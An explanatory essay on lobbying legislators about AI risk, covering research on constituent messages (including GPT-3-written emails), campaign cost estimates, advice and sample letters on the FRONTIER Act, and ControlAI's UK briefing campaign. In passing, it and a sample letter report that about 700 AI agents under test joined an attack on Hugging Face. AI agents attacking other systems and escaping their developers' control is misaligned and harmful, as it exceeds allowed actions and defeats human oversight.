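Some researchers put a small experiment inside a survey. Each official sees only one version of a letter, so officials don't know what comparison the researchers are making. Butler and Dynes used this method and found that state and local policymakers thought constituents who disagreed with them knew less about the issue. Bergan, Shulman and Carnahan then asked local officials to judge an email about the minimum wage. Bergan explains that officials gave writers they disagreed with lower ratings on all five qualities in the survey,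 including sincerity. But they thought a writer understood the issue better if the email summarised and cited a relevant study. Saying "I have read a lot about this" helped less. The officials were rating imaginary messages, though, and a better rating might not change a vote.

*E-mail communication and the policy process in the state legislature* surveyed legislators in eight states and found that their view of an email's impact depended on who had sent it. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports that the volume of messages had no effect on legislators' responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on obscure ones. The paper argues that a high volume of messages used to show that many people cared enough to make the effort of writing letters, but with email it may show only that someone has a mailing list. Legislators then have to decide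 whether they trust the sender.

### Letters written by AI

AI has made it even easier to send legislators large numbers of letters, because it can vary the identical wording that made form letters easy to spot. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University sent about 32,000 emails on six policy issues to more than 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to the GPT-3 emails only about two percentage points less often than to the students' emails.

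The 2020 experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Current models write far better, so offices probably find their letters harder to detect. But staff now know that any letter might come from a machine, which few had reason to suspect then. An office could respond by discounting all written messages, including those constituents wrote themselves. The experiment couldn't measure such discounting because it counted replies, and offices can answer a letter without giving it any weight.

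If offices do trust mail less, contact that is harder to fake should become more valuable. A conversation in which a legislator can ask questions is still much harder to automate than an email. In testimony to the House, Neblo (2025) drew on nineteen years of field experiments with deliberative town halls. He also reported an autumn 2025 survey of 1,001 American adults, who deeply distrusted institutions but were willing to try new ways of engaging with them when the opportunity seemed authentic and likely to matter.

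### What a message campaign might cost

*Writing Your Representatives* uses the New Hampshire and Michigan results to estimate how many messages it takes to change the outcome of a vote. It multiplies the shift in support per message by the number of legislators and by the chance that a one-point shift would change the result. That chance comes from congressional voting records. The paper assumes smaller effects than the experiments found. To apply the state estimate to Congress, it scales the figure up by population, then doubles it because federal issues attract more attention.

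| | Messages per changed outcome (90% range) | Cost per changed outcome (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 17,000 (6,200 to 130,000) | $440,000 ($31,000 to $3.8 million) |
| California | – | $3.1 million ($220,000 to $27 million) |
| US Congress | 2.2 million (810,000 to 17 million) | $58 million ($4 million to $500 million) |

The costs are for volunteers' time, valued at about $26 a message, not money a campaign has to raise. The estimates are medians, but the essay also gives an average of $17 million for Congress. The average is lower because it is based on results per dollar, which gives more weight to the possibility that the cost is low. For example, if changing an outcome were equally likely to cost $10 million or $100 million, spending $100 million would change 5.5 outcomes on average, at about $18 million each.

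A simpler calculation starts with 22 calls to each of Michigan's 148 legislators, or 3,256 calls. If these raise support by 12 points, and one vote in ten is close enough for that shift to change the result, changing one outcome takes about 33,000 calls on average. If calls after the first 22 add nothing, a campaign that makes 65 to each legislator needs about 96,000. On these assumptions, a campaign would do better to spread its calls over more legislators or bills than to concentrate them on a few offices.

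The essay's figure for Congress responds just as strongly to changes in its assumptions.

| Changed assumption | Cost per changed outcome in Congress |
|---|---|
| None | $58 million |
| Volunteers' time is worth half as much | $29 million |
| Each message has half the effect | $116 million |
| Federal issues make the task ten times harder, not twice | $290 million |
| Form letters take a tenth of the time and have half the effect | $12 million |
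| Form letters take a tenth of the time and have a fiftieth of the effect | $290 million |
| The campaign has to begin before anyone knows whether there will be a vote, and one bill in ten gets one | $580 million |

The essay's scaling from state to nation also looks too steep. Its figures for Congress are about 130 times its figures for Michigan, but the United States has about 34 times Michigan's population, and doubling that gives 68. The essay's model presumably starts from a smaller state. Scaling from Michigan instead would cut the estimate for Congress to about $30 million.

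The estimate is too uncertain to show that message campaigns are a better use of money than lobbying or research. It is more useful to a person deciding whether to send a message. In the essay's model, 19,000 messages have a 1 percent chance of changing a vote in Congress, so a single message has about one chance in two million. Whether that chance is worth ten minutes of someone's time depends on how much good the bill would do.

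### Why AI bills may be different

Legislators were unusually easy to influence on the Michigan bill. The parties hadn't taken clear positions, and few other groups were campaigning on it, although at least one conservative Christian group opposed it. Bergan expects smaller effects on more publicised and polarising issues. Frontier AI has become one of those issues, and it drew heavy super PAC spending in the midterms. A legislator will learn less from 22 calls after already hearing from party leaders, donors and several companies.

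Opponents of an AI bill can also stop it before it reaches a vote that constituents could influence. Both constituent experiments, in New Hampshire and Michigan, concerned bills that were going to the floor, whereas most AI bills in Congress never leave committee. A campaign can't infer from these results whether constituents' calls would have outweighed the White House's letter against Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah, or whether calls can persuade a committee chair to schedule a bill, which is the decision that matters most for many AI proposals.

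Members of the US House also have far more constituents than members of the Michigan House, with more than 750,000 each compared with about 90,000. Congressional offices each received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, according to figures cited in *Writing Your Representatives*, and they may receive twice as many now, so three emails would hardly be noticed.

The experiments are a better guide to the many state AI bills that get little attention than to prominent federal ones. A bill on how a state agency buys software, for example, may be as obscure as an anti-bullying policy. Many legislators also haven't settled their views on AI, and the parties are divided internally, so legislators could be easier to persuade on AI than on taxes or abortion. For a well-known federal bill on frontier developers, though, an effect far below 12 points seems more likely, and the evidence doesn't rule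 out zero effect.

Campaign groups could test whether calls change legislators' support for a bill by randomising which legislators their supporters call first. A single state has too few legislators for this. If about half would support the bill anyway, reliably detecting a 5-percentage-point effect would take roughly 3,100 legislators, more than two-fifths of all state legislators in the country. But states often copy AI bills from one another, so a group working on similar bills in many states could pool the results over several sessions.

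## How a constituent can contact a legislator about AI risk

A message to a legislator can fail for reasons unrelated to its argument, such as going to an office with no say over the bill or arriving after the vote. Constituents can easily avoid most of these mistakes by settling a few things before writing.

### Choosing the office

An American worried about frontier AI can write to Congress or to their state legislature. A federal law would cover developers across the country, but states pass a much larger share of their AI bills, and state legislators usually get less mail. A constituent may need to contact both. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on frontier developers, would stop states from imposing the duties at the core of Doug Fiefia's Utah bill. A Utah resident who wants Fiefia's bill to pass therefore has a reason to write to Congress too.

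Within Congress, the right office to contact depends on which chamber has the bill. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a House bill, so only representatives can cosponsor it. A senator asked to cosponsor it will probably reply that they will keep the writer's views in mind if the bill reaches the Senate, a response that usually means the message went to the wrong chamber.

Members of Congress have offices in Washington and in their home district or state. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, explains in its *US Lobbying Guide* that the Washington office handles policy, while local offices mostly help constituents with problems such as delayed benefits. A letter about a bill should go to the Washington office.

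In Britain, constituents write to their own MP and should include their home address. The government had no frontier AI bill on its list of bills in September 2026, so asking an MP to vote for one would achieve little. An MP can put a written question to the technology secretary, or forward the constituent's letter to a minister and ask for a response.

### Finding the bill and its stage

Congress.gov lists each federal bill's text, sponsors, committees and latest action. LegiScan does the same for federal and state bills. A bill's action history is more informative than any progress score. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed "25% progression" for the FRONTIER Act, although the bill had only been introduced in the House and referred to two committees.

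The record also shows that the Energy and Commerce Committee has the main responsibility for H.R. 9925. PauseAI's list of relevant House committees leaves it out, so someone relying on that list might not realise that their representative sits on the committee.

News reports sometimes confuse a bill with earlier drafts. Keith reports that Fiefia criticised a three-year preemption provision in the "Frontier AI Act", but that provision comes from the June draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) mentions no three-year limit. If a constituent complains about a clause that isn't in the bill, staff have an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the letter.

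A request can also go out of date in days. Maggie Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills on AI chip exports to the annual defence package. A letter asking Congress to add them would now be too late. Most members have only to decide how to vote on the whole package.

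### Settling on one request

A message to a legislator needs to ask for an action, because a legislator can agree that AI is worrying without doing anything about it. The best request is one the office has the power to grant and the constituent can check afterwards.

| Situation | A request the office can grant | Who can grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Bill in a House committee | Cosponsor the bill | Any representative |
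| Bill in the legislator's own committee | Press the chair for a hearing, or propose an amendment | Committee members |
| Vote scheduled | Vote for or against | Any member of that chamber |
| Bill through one chamber | Support or oppose it in the other | Members of the second chamber |
| No bill yet | Make a public statement, or join a caucus | Any legislator |

A constituent who mostly likes a bill can ask for an amendment. For example, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let a Commerce Department official raise the bill's compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, the official couldn't extend the law to those models. A constituent whose representative sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee could ask for an amendment that lets the official lower the thresholds too.

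When there is no suitable bill, an American could ask their representative to join the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to help Congress respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Joining requires little of a member, so it is easier to get than a vote, but it commits them to less.

If a message asks only for concern, the usual result is a reply saying that the legislator shares it.

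### The 2025 campaign against a moratorium

The 2025 campaign against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws is a good example of a narrow request with a deadline. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had put the moratorium into a budget bill that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd Rule lets any senator object to a provision in such a bill if it isn't really about the budget, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes.

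Campaigners gave supporters a short phone script for asking their senators to raise this objection. They also suggested calling the party leaders and members of the Senate Budget Committee, and repeating the calls every day until the moratorium was removed. The request concerned one provision, any senator could grant it, and the Senate was about to vote on the bill.

The request was weak because it focused on procedure, and Senate offices already knew the rule. A Republican who cared about states' rights might have been more interested in which of their own state's laws the moratorium would block.

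On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, Broadband Breakfast reports. The calls may have helped, but we can't tell how much, because there was no randomly chosen group of senators who weren't called to compare against. More influential people also opposed the moratorium, including 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors who wrote to Congress. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had negotiated a compromise but abandoned it shortly before the vote.

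The margin also makes the change of opinion look larger than it was, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. Senators removed the moratorium by amendment, not through the Byrd Rule objection that callers had been told to request.

### Writing the message

The message should give the request first, then one reason with a source, then why the issue matters to the writer. In *Ask the expert*, Bergan (2023) recommends citing good evidence, especially to an official who disagrees. In his survey of local officials, citing a study didn't make the writer seem less sincere or less representative of the community, so doing so appears to have no drawback.

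The source cited should be as close to the facts as possible. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) connects the FRONTIER Act to the July attack on Hugging Face, but describes the attacker as a single "thingamajig" that broke free, when about 700 agents took part. PauseAI suggests citing the Gladstone Report, a 2024 study for the State Department that warned of extinction from AI. The report is a reasonable source, but a sceptical office may find a documented incident from this year harder to dismiss than a forecast.

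PauseAI also recommends linking the request to the legislator's existing priorities. A supporter of H.R. 9925 could tell a Republican that the bill would prevent a patchwork of state rules, as Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues. Many Democrats would see that as a reason to hesitate, so it would be better to mention the bill's audits and incident reports to them.

Staff may discount letters that look copied or machine-written, so it helps for constituents to use their own words. They can use a chatbot to check spelling or shorten a draft, but their personal reason for writing should be true and specific to them.

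### Tools from campaign groups

Several campaign groups offer tools or guides that reduce the work. They differ in what they ask a legislator to do.

| Tool or guide | Legislators it covers | What it asks for | What the sender can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | US federal and state | Depends on the topics the sender selects | Offices, topics and the draft |
| Future of Life Institute | A sender's US representative and senators | Action on "unsafe AI development" | The draft |
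| ControlAI | Those outside the US and UK, which have separate tools | A public call for laws against superintelligence | Everything, since the sender copies the text into their own email |
| PauseAI, US guide | Congress | Support for a named bill, or another specific action | Everything, since the sender writes the message or holds the meeting |
| PauseAI, global tips | Any national government | Work towards a pause in training and a treaty | Everything |

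The Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* and the Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* find the right offices, draft the message and send it. They are the quickest choice for someone who would otherwise not write at all. The Future of Life Institute also forwards any reply. Both pages introduce the message by its subject rather than a specific request, so the sender should check that the draft asks for something the office can do. If it doesn't, the sender can add a bill number and a request to the first line.

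ControlAI's *Write to your representative* supplies a complete letter asking the legislator to make a statement. A legislator can do this without waiting for a bill, and it is easy to check whether they have. However, the request doesn't appear until the sixth paragraph, and a busy staff member may stop reading before then. Moving that paragraph to the top and cutting most of the others would improve the letter.

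PauseAI's *Tips for effective lobbying* tells people to describe AI as an emergency and not to tone the message down. This may work better for finding a politician to lead a treaty campaign than for persuading an office that is undecided about a modest reporting rule. PauseAI's US guide is more flexible and advises people to start from the legislator's own interests. The tips also mention publishing a letter with prominent signatories, but warn that this can put a government on the defensive.

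The groups' requests can conflict. If a constituent who supports audits sends a letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, the office will record a request for a ban rather than for audits.

### Email, call or meeting

Email suits most requests made at least a week or two before a decision. The sender can include a bill number and a source for staff to check, and keeps a copy. A phone call is better when the vote is only days away, because staff can record the caller's position at once. The caller needs to give only their name, town, bill number and request. Calls are a poor way to explain anything complicated, since the person answering is often a junior staffer.

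A meeting lets staff ask questions, and congressional staff rank visits from constituents above other kinds of contact. But PauseAI tells people to allow four to six weeks between the request and the meeting. Someone who asked on 7 December 2026 could expect to meet between 4 and 18 January, after H.R. 9925 has lapsed. They could still use the meeting to discuss the next version of the bill.

PauseAI ranks a visit to the Washington office first, a video call with that office second and a visit to the district office third. It suggests dividing a half-hour meeting into five minutes of introductions, ten on the problem, five on the request and ten on questions to the staff. The visitor will probably meet staff rather than the legislator, and they can rarely promise anything on the spot. Useful questions include what the office dislikes about the bill and whose view would matter to it. The visitor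 can also bring a two-page summary for staff to pass on.

In the experiment with CREDO Action's members, fewer than half of the congressional offices met anyone from the group, so the guide's promise that anyone persistent enough will get a meeting is too optimistic.

### Following up and recording the reply

PauseAI recommends following up a meeting with a thank-you email that repeats the request, another message two weeks later, and a second meeting after at least four weeks if there is something new to discuss. If an email goes unanswered, it is reasonable to call after two weeks, or earlier if the vote is soon. The caller can ask which staff member handles technology and whether the legislator has a position on the bill.

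A form reply thanks the writer for their interest in AI, describes the legislator's general views and doesn't answer the request. Offices use standard replies for most mail, so receiving one doesn't prove that nobody read the letter. The best response is a short follow-up with a question that staff can answer in a sentence, such as "Will the congresswoman cosponsor H.R. 9925?" If the office replies with how the legislator voted, the message came too late to affect that vote, but the writer can still thank the legislator or object, and ask about the next decision.

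A useful record of each contact includes the date, the office, the staff member's name, the request and the reply. The reply should be recorded in the office's own words, because "supports the goals of the bill" is not a promise to vote for it. Campaigners who count such replies as votes may overestimate the bill's support, and the public list of cosponsors is a good check. If an office doesn't reply, that should be recorded as "no answer" rather than as opposition.

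### A sample message in support of a bill

This message concerns H.R. 9925, which was still pending in early December 2026. It is for a constituent whose representative hasn't cosponsored the bill and will return to Congress in January. The dental practice is invented, and a sender should replace it with a true reason of their own.

> **Subject: Please cosponsor H.R. 9925**
>
> Dear Representative [name],
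>
> I live in [town and ZIP code], and I am asking you to cosponsor H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. In July, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, according to METR, a nonprofit that investigated. H.R. 9925 would require companies that train the most powerful AI models to tell the Commerce Department when they lose control of one. My dental practice keeps patients' records online, and I want officials to learn of such failures in time to warn businesses like mine. The bill lapses on January 3, so please tell me by December 18 whether you will cosponsor it.
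>
> Sincerely,
> [Name and street address]

The opening sentence identifies the writer as a constituent and states the request, so staff can record both even if they read no further. The account of the attack gives one documented fact and names a source that staff can look up. It doesn't claim that AI will soon cause a catastrophe, because the attack wouldn't prove that.

The sentence about reporting connects that incident to a particular duty in the bill. It deliberately leaves out any claim that the bill would have covered the July attack, because the bill requires developers to report "loss of control" incidents but doesn't define the phrase. A company might argue that an evaluation gone wrong doesn't qualify.

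The dental practice explains why this constituent cares and makes the letter harder to mistake for a copied one. The closing sentence sets a deadline and asks a yes-or-no question. If the representative is already a cosponsor, the writer should thank them and ask them to press the committee's leaders for a hearing. Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, so the writer should also check the bill's latest action before using this text.

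Even if a legislator agrees to support the bill, it is unlikely to pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January. That support would show the bill's authors whom to approach then, but the next version may be quite different. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's rewrite would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. A constituent should therefore read the new text before asking anyone to support it.

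### A version for an opponent

People oppose H.R. 9925 for nearly opposite reasons. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, warns that too few assessors may get federal licences and that the shortage would favour established companies. It also reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government reviews because he thinks third-party audits aren't enough. A constituent's message has to give a reason, because an office that records only "opposes H.R. 9925" won't know which objection the constituent has.

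> **Subject: Please do not cosponsor H.R. 9925**
>
> Dear Representative [name],
>
> I live in [town and ZIP code], and I am asking you not to cosponsor H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Section 5 would make the largest AI developers hire assessors that the Commerce Department has licensed. If only a few firms get licences, the wait for an assessment could delay new models. The same section would protect assessors from most lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. My software business depends on these models, and I don't want to pay for delays without better protection in return. Please tell me by December 18 whether you will stay off the bill.
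>
> Sincerely,
> [Name and street address]

The message refers to "the largest AI developers" because only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed assessor. A letter claiming that the bill would force start-ups to hire one would be wrong, and staff could easily check. The shortage of assessors is a prediction, so the message uses "if". The protection from lawsuits is in the bill's text, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

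A constituent who objects to preempting state law could replace the four sentences on assessors and the software business with "Section 9 would stop our state from adding its own audit and incident-reporting rules for AI developers." Constituents in California, New York or Illinois could name their own state's law, since Trahan's summary lists all three states' laws as targets. If preemption is their only objection, a better request would be for the representative to support Trahan's rewrite, because it would let stricter state laws stand.

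## How an organisation briefs legislators on AI risk

An organisation can visit hundreds of offices, return to the sympathetic ones and offer them draft text to introduce, whereas a constituent usually writes to one office about one bill. ControlAI, the nonprofit behind one of the letter-writing tools, has done this in its UK campaign against superintelligence since late 2024 and has published more about its meetings than most lobbying organisations.

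### From a cold email to a bill

The campaign has five steps, and fewer people take each one than the one before.

| Step | What happens | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cold outreach | ControlAI writes to parliamentarians it has never met | More than 160 meetings by May 2026 |
| Briefing | Staff explain the risk, usually in about 45 minutes | 140 introductory briefings by one adviser to February 2026 |
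| Signature | The parliamentarian backs a short statement | 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 |
| Public statement | Supporters raise the issue in debates and the press | Two House of Lords debates in January 2026 |
| Parliamentary action | Supporters propose a change in the law | An amendment in March 2026 and a bill in September |

The figures for meetings and signatures come from an assessment that lgonza (2026) and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. Its adviser, Leticia García Martínez, first looked for members with a known interest in AI, which was slow, and then wrote to members who had shown none. More of them agreed to meet than she expected, according to her account in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). She followed up unanswered messages, and some people thanked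 her for it. At the end of each meeting she tried to ask which colleague might also be interested.

A parliamentarian attended 126 of the 140 introductory briefings, and only staff attended the other 14. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) gives the breakdown as 42 percent MPs, 35 percent members of the Lords and 22 percent members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

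ControlAI asks legislators to sign a statement that begins by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The signatories then praise specialised AI, warn that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. Of the 125 signatories in May, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two chambers. About 47 were therefore MPs, or 7 percent of the House of Commons.

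García Martínez found the first ten supporters the hardest to get, because nobody wanted to go first. The number of supporters then rose steadily to 40 or 50. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and signatures came faster for the same effort.

In December 2025 some MPs called in debates and articles for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Lords debated the subject twice the next month. In the first debate, one peer asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and seek an international ban, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes parliamentary records. The government's reply to the second debate, in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), was mostly about growth. The government listed a £500 million programme for British start-ups and five zones for data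 centres, and argued that the country's resilience depends on being competitive in AI.

### How many legislators sign, and why

About one in three of the lawmakers whom García Martínez had briefed by May 2025 signed the statement. A year later, ControlAI put the rate at about 48.5 percent. The later figure excludes people who supported the campaign before their briefing and people who signed without being briefed, so the two rates may not be strictly comparable.

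If the 48.5 percent covers the whole campaign, recent briefings led to signatures much more often than early ones. If there were 150 first briefings, for example, that rate implies about 73 signatures. The first 70 briefings produced about 23, so the next 80 would have produced about 50, a success rate of just over 60 percent. ControlAI may have become more persuasive, and a list of colleagues who have already signed is reassuring. But supporters also tend to introduce people who are likely to agree with them, which would raise the rate even if the briefings hadn't improved.

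On the same assumption, about 50 people signed without a briefing. Emails from constituents account for few of them. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced 5 to 10 signatures according to the assessment, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. About three advisers worked for 16 months to get 125 signatures, which is roughly eight working days per signature. Sending an email with ControlAI's tool might take two minutes, so 1,000 to 2,000 emails would take volunteers four to eight working days. The two methods therefore seem to take similar amounts of time per signature, although volunteers are unpaid. García Martínez also thinks the emails made meetings easier to get, which a count of direct signatures leaves out.

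### What ControlAI learned from the meetings

Legislators and their staff have very little time to learn about AI. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 knew AI mostly through occasional use of chatbots such as ChatGPT. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Few offices will read a technical paper, so they need a briefing they can understand without one. García Martínez avoids jargon and gives legislators lines they can repeat, because they will have to explain why they signed something.

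She also relies on experts to make the central claim. If she says AI could cause human extinction, legislators ask how, and she has to prove it with no authority of her own. So she shows them the 2023 statement by AI scientists and company heads, with its list of signatories. Some legislators suspect that the heads of AI companies exaggerate the danger to attract investors. She answers that independent scientists signed too, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner, left Google so he could speak about the risks.

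The 2023 statement says that the risk deserves priority, but it doesn't recommend a ban or any other law. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had signed the 2023 statement, did not. Expert support is therefore broader for ControlAI's concern about the risk than for the ban it proposes.

A third lesson came from a parliamentarian who interrupted a briefing to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." Since then García Martínez has tried to mention possible next steps early in the meeting. A member can, for example, ask a question in committee or add their name to an amendment.

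Her last major lesson is to decide in advance which parts of a proposal can be given up. She compares a policy to a building, where some parts are structural and others decorative, and warns campaigners not to lose the building permit by insisting on a particular windowsill. Someone who wants a price on carbon, for instance, might accept either a tax or tradable permits. In an AI audit bill, the auditor's independence would probably be essential, but campaigners could accept a deadline of 15 days for reporting incidents instead of ten.

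Parliamentarians are polite and won't tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time, so García Martínez sensibly counts signatures and introductions, not compliments. But the lessons come from one adviser's experience, and nobody has tested whether a briefing that ignored them would do worse.

### Whether the campaign is as effective as its allies claim

lgonza and the co-author call the campaign among the fastest and most resource-efficient they found in recent British political history. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose all of this. Their case rests on a comparison with eight other campaigns. The monthly rates below are calculated from their totals.

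| Campaign | Who signed up | Time taken | Sign-ups a month | Authors' rating of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 | High |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | Moderate to high |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 | Moderate |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 3.7 | High |
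| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net-zero policies | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 1.4 | Medium |
| Results UK, on global poverty | 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 0.8 | Low |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 | Low |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 576 | High |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | – | Very low |

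The last two rows can't be compared with the rest, since local councillors and voters aren't national legislators. Among the others, ControlAI comes second, but its rank depends on the start date and on who is counted. García Martínez says that she began asking parliamentarians for support in September 2024, three months before the start date used in the assessment. Counting from then, over 20 months, the rate falls to 6.3 supporters a month, below that of the People's Pledge. If only MPs are counted, ControlAI signed up about 2.9 a month over 16 months, the same rate as Zero Hour, which took far longer but has 192 MPs.

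The requests also differ in how much they ask of MPs. The 412 MPs who backed The Big Ask signed an early day motion, which was an easy request because Parliament almost never debates these formal statements. Zero Hour asks MPs to support a particular bill. ControlAI's statement names no bill and asks the government to do something Labour had already promised in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign it out of loyalty to the manifesto and a Conservative could sign it to point out a broken promise. The paper rates both ControlAI's request and Zero Hour's as "high", though a sceptic might reasonably rate ControlAI's lower.

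In ControlAI's favour, its subject was much less familiar than climate change, which most of Parliament already accepted was a problem when the climate campaigns began. According to the assessment, only one sitting legislator in the world, the US Representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI when ControlAI started. Getting 125 signatures from that starting point with about three advisers is impressive, whatever its exact rank.

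A signature can also mean different things to different people. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) interviewed Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who leads the campaign there. For her, success would include recognising superintelligence as a security threat, putting guardrails in place and investing seriously in Britain's own AI industry. Such investment is compatible with a ban on superintelligence, but the 125 signatories asked for binding regulation, so they can't all be counted as supporters of a ban.

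ControlAI's campaign has so far produced much less law than Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, the most successful of the other campaigns. The Climate Change Bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the Big Ask began and became law in 2008. Friends of the Earth had about 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and it also persuaded the government. ControlAI has mostly met backbenchers, whereas AI companies mostly meet ministers.

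It is hard to know how many people would have signed anyway as AI became more prominent. García Martínez herself attributes part of the change to the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. The randomised experiments on lobbyists found no measurable effect from giving legislators information, which is another reason for caution, though none of them tested a long personal briefing on an unfamiliar subject.

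In a country where it is just starting, ControlAI could cheaply run an experiment by briefing a random half of the legislators first and comparing how often each half mentioned superintelligence in debates over the next six months. Signatures would be a poor measure because ControlAI asks for them at the briefing. The assessment recommends more funding for the group as highly cost-effective. Justifying that recommendation would require this kind of evidence and some estimate of how signatures affect the chance of a law.

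### What happened to the amendment and the bill

New clause 12 (NC12) was the campaign's first attempt to change the law. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, tabled it on 18 March 2026 as an amendment to a government bill on cybersecurity. It would have let the Secretary of State order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. It would also have required a report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how the group worked with Sobel on the proposal.

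Eleven other MPs from three parties backed the amendment. At most about a quarter of the MPs who signed ControlAI's statement did so.

lgonza's assessment calls the tabling of NC12 the first time that Parliament had considered binding powers of this kind. But any MP can table an amendment, and tabling it doesn't oblige anyone to debate it. On 3 June UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) still recorded that the House had not considered it. The Commons finished its work on the bill on 16 June. MPs voted on three other amendments that day, all of which failed, and then passed the bill, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). NC12 didn't get a vote.

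The bill then moved to the Lords, which gave it a second reading on 14 July and examined it in committee on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Peers can propose amendments that the Commons never voted on, so a similar clause could return in the Lords. Its reach would be limited because a British minister cannot shut down data centres abroad.

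Sobel introduced a more ambitious proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, on 8 September. ControlAI drafted it and had openly invited parliamentarians to table it. According to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the bill would make developing superintelligence a crime punishable by large fines or imprisonment. The government would also have to monitor and restrict work that leads to superintelligence, and seek an international agreement to ban it.

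The bill has almost no chance of becoming law in its present form. It is a private member's bill, and the government said on the day of its introduction that a ban was not the "right approach". *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) also reports that ministers were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. MPs often introduce such bills to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel had argued beforehand that the bill would make the government confront the threat, and he wants AI safety to feature in Britain's presidency of the G20 next year.

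Even with government support, the bill would be difficult to enforce. It defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by evading or overriding human authorities. Nobody can test a system for that ability before building it, so the bill also covers earlier stages of development. Its reach would depend on which stages officials chose to restrict. According to Parallel Parliament, a speaker in the Lords had pointed to the 14-day limit on growing human embryos for research, which the Warnock committee proposed in the 1980s, before scientists could keep embryos alive that long. The limit is a good example of a rule made before the capability existed, but it is easier to apply because laboratories can simply count the days, whereas there is no equally simple measure of how close a model is to superintelligence.

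### Canada and Washington

ControlAI has tried the same method elsewhere with very few staff. In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months. Andrea Miotti (2026), the group's founder, credits this work with a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. He testified, as did Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, among others. Hearings put the issue on the official record, which a signature does not. But all the witnesses Miotti names are prominent critics of the race to build superintelligence, so it is hard to tell from his list how their arguments fared against opposition.

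In the United States, ControlAI used the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff to brief 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. It mostly met staff in Washington, whereas in Britain a parliamentarian attended nine out of ten of García Martínez's introductory briefings. By January 2026, people in both countries had sent more than 160,000 messages through ControlAI's tools. The British total was still little more than 10,000 in May, so nearly all of those messages must have gone to American legislators. ControlAI has published no comparable count of what they achieved.

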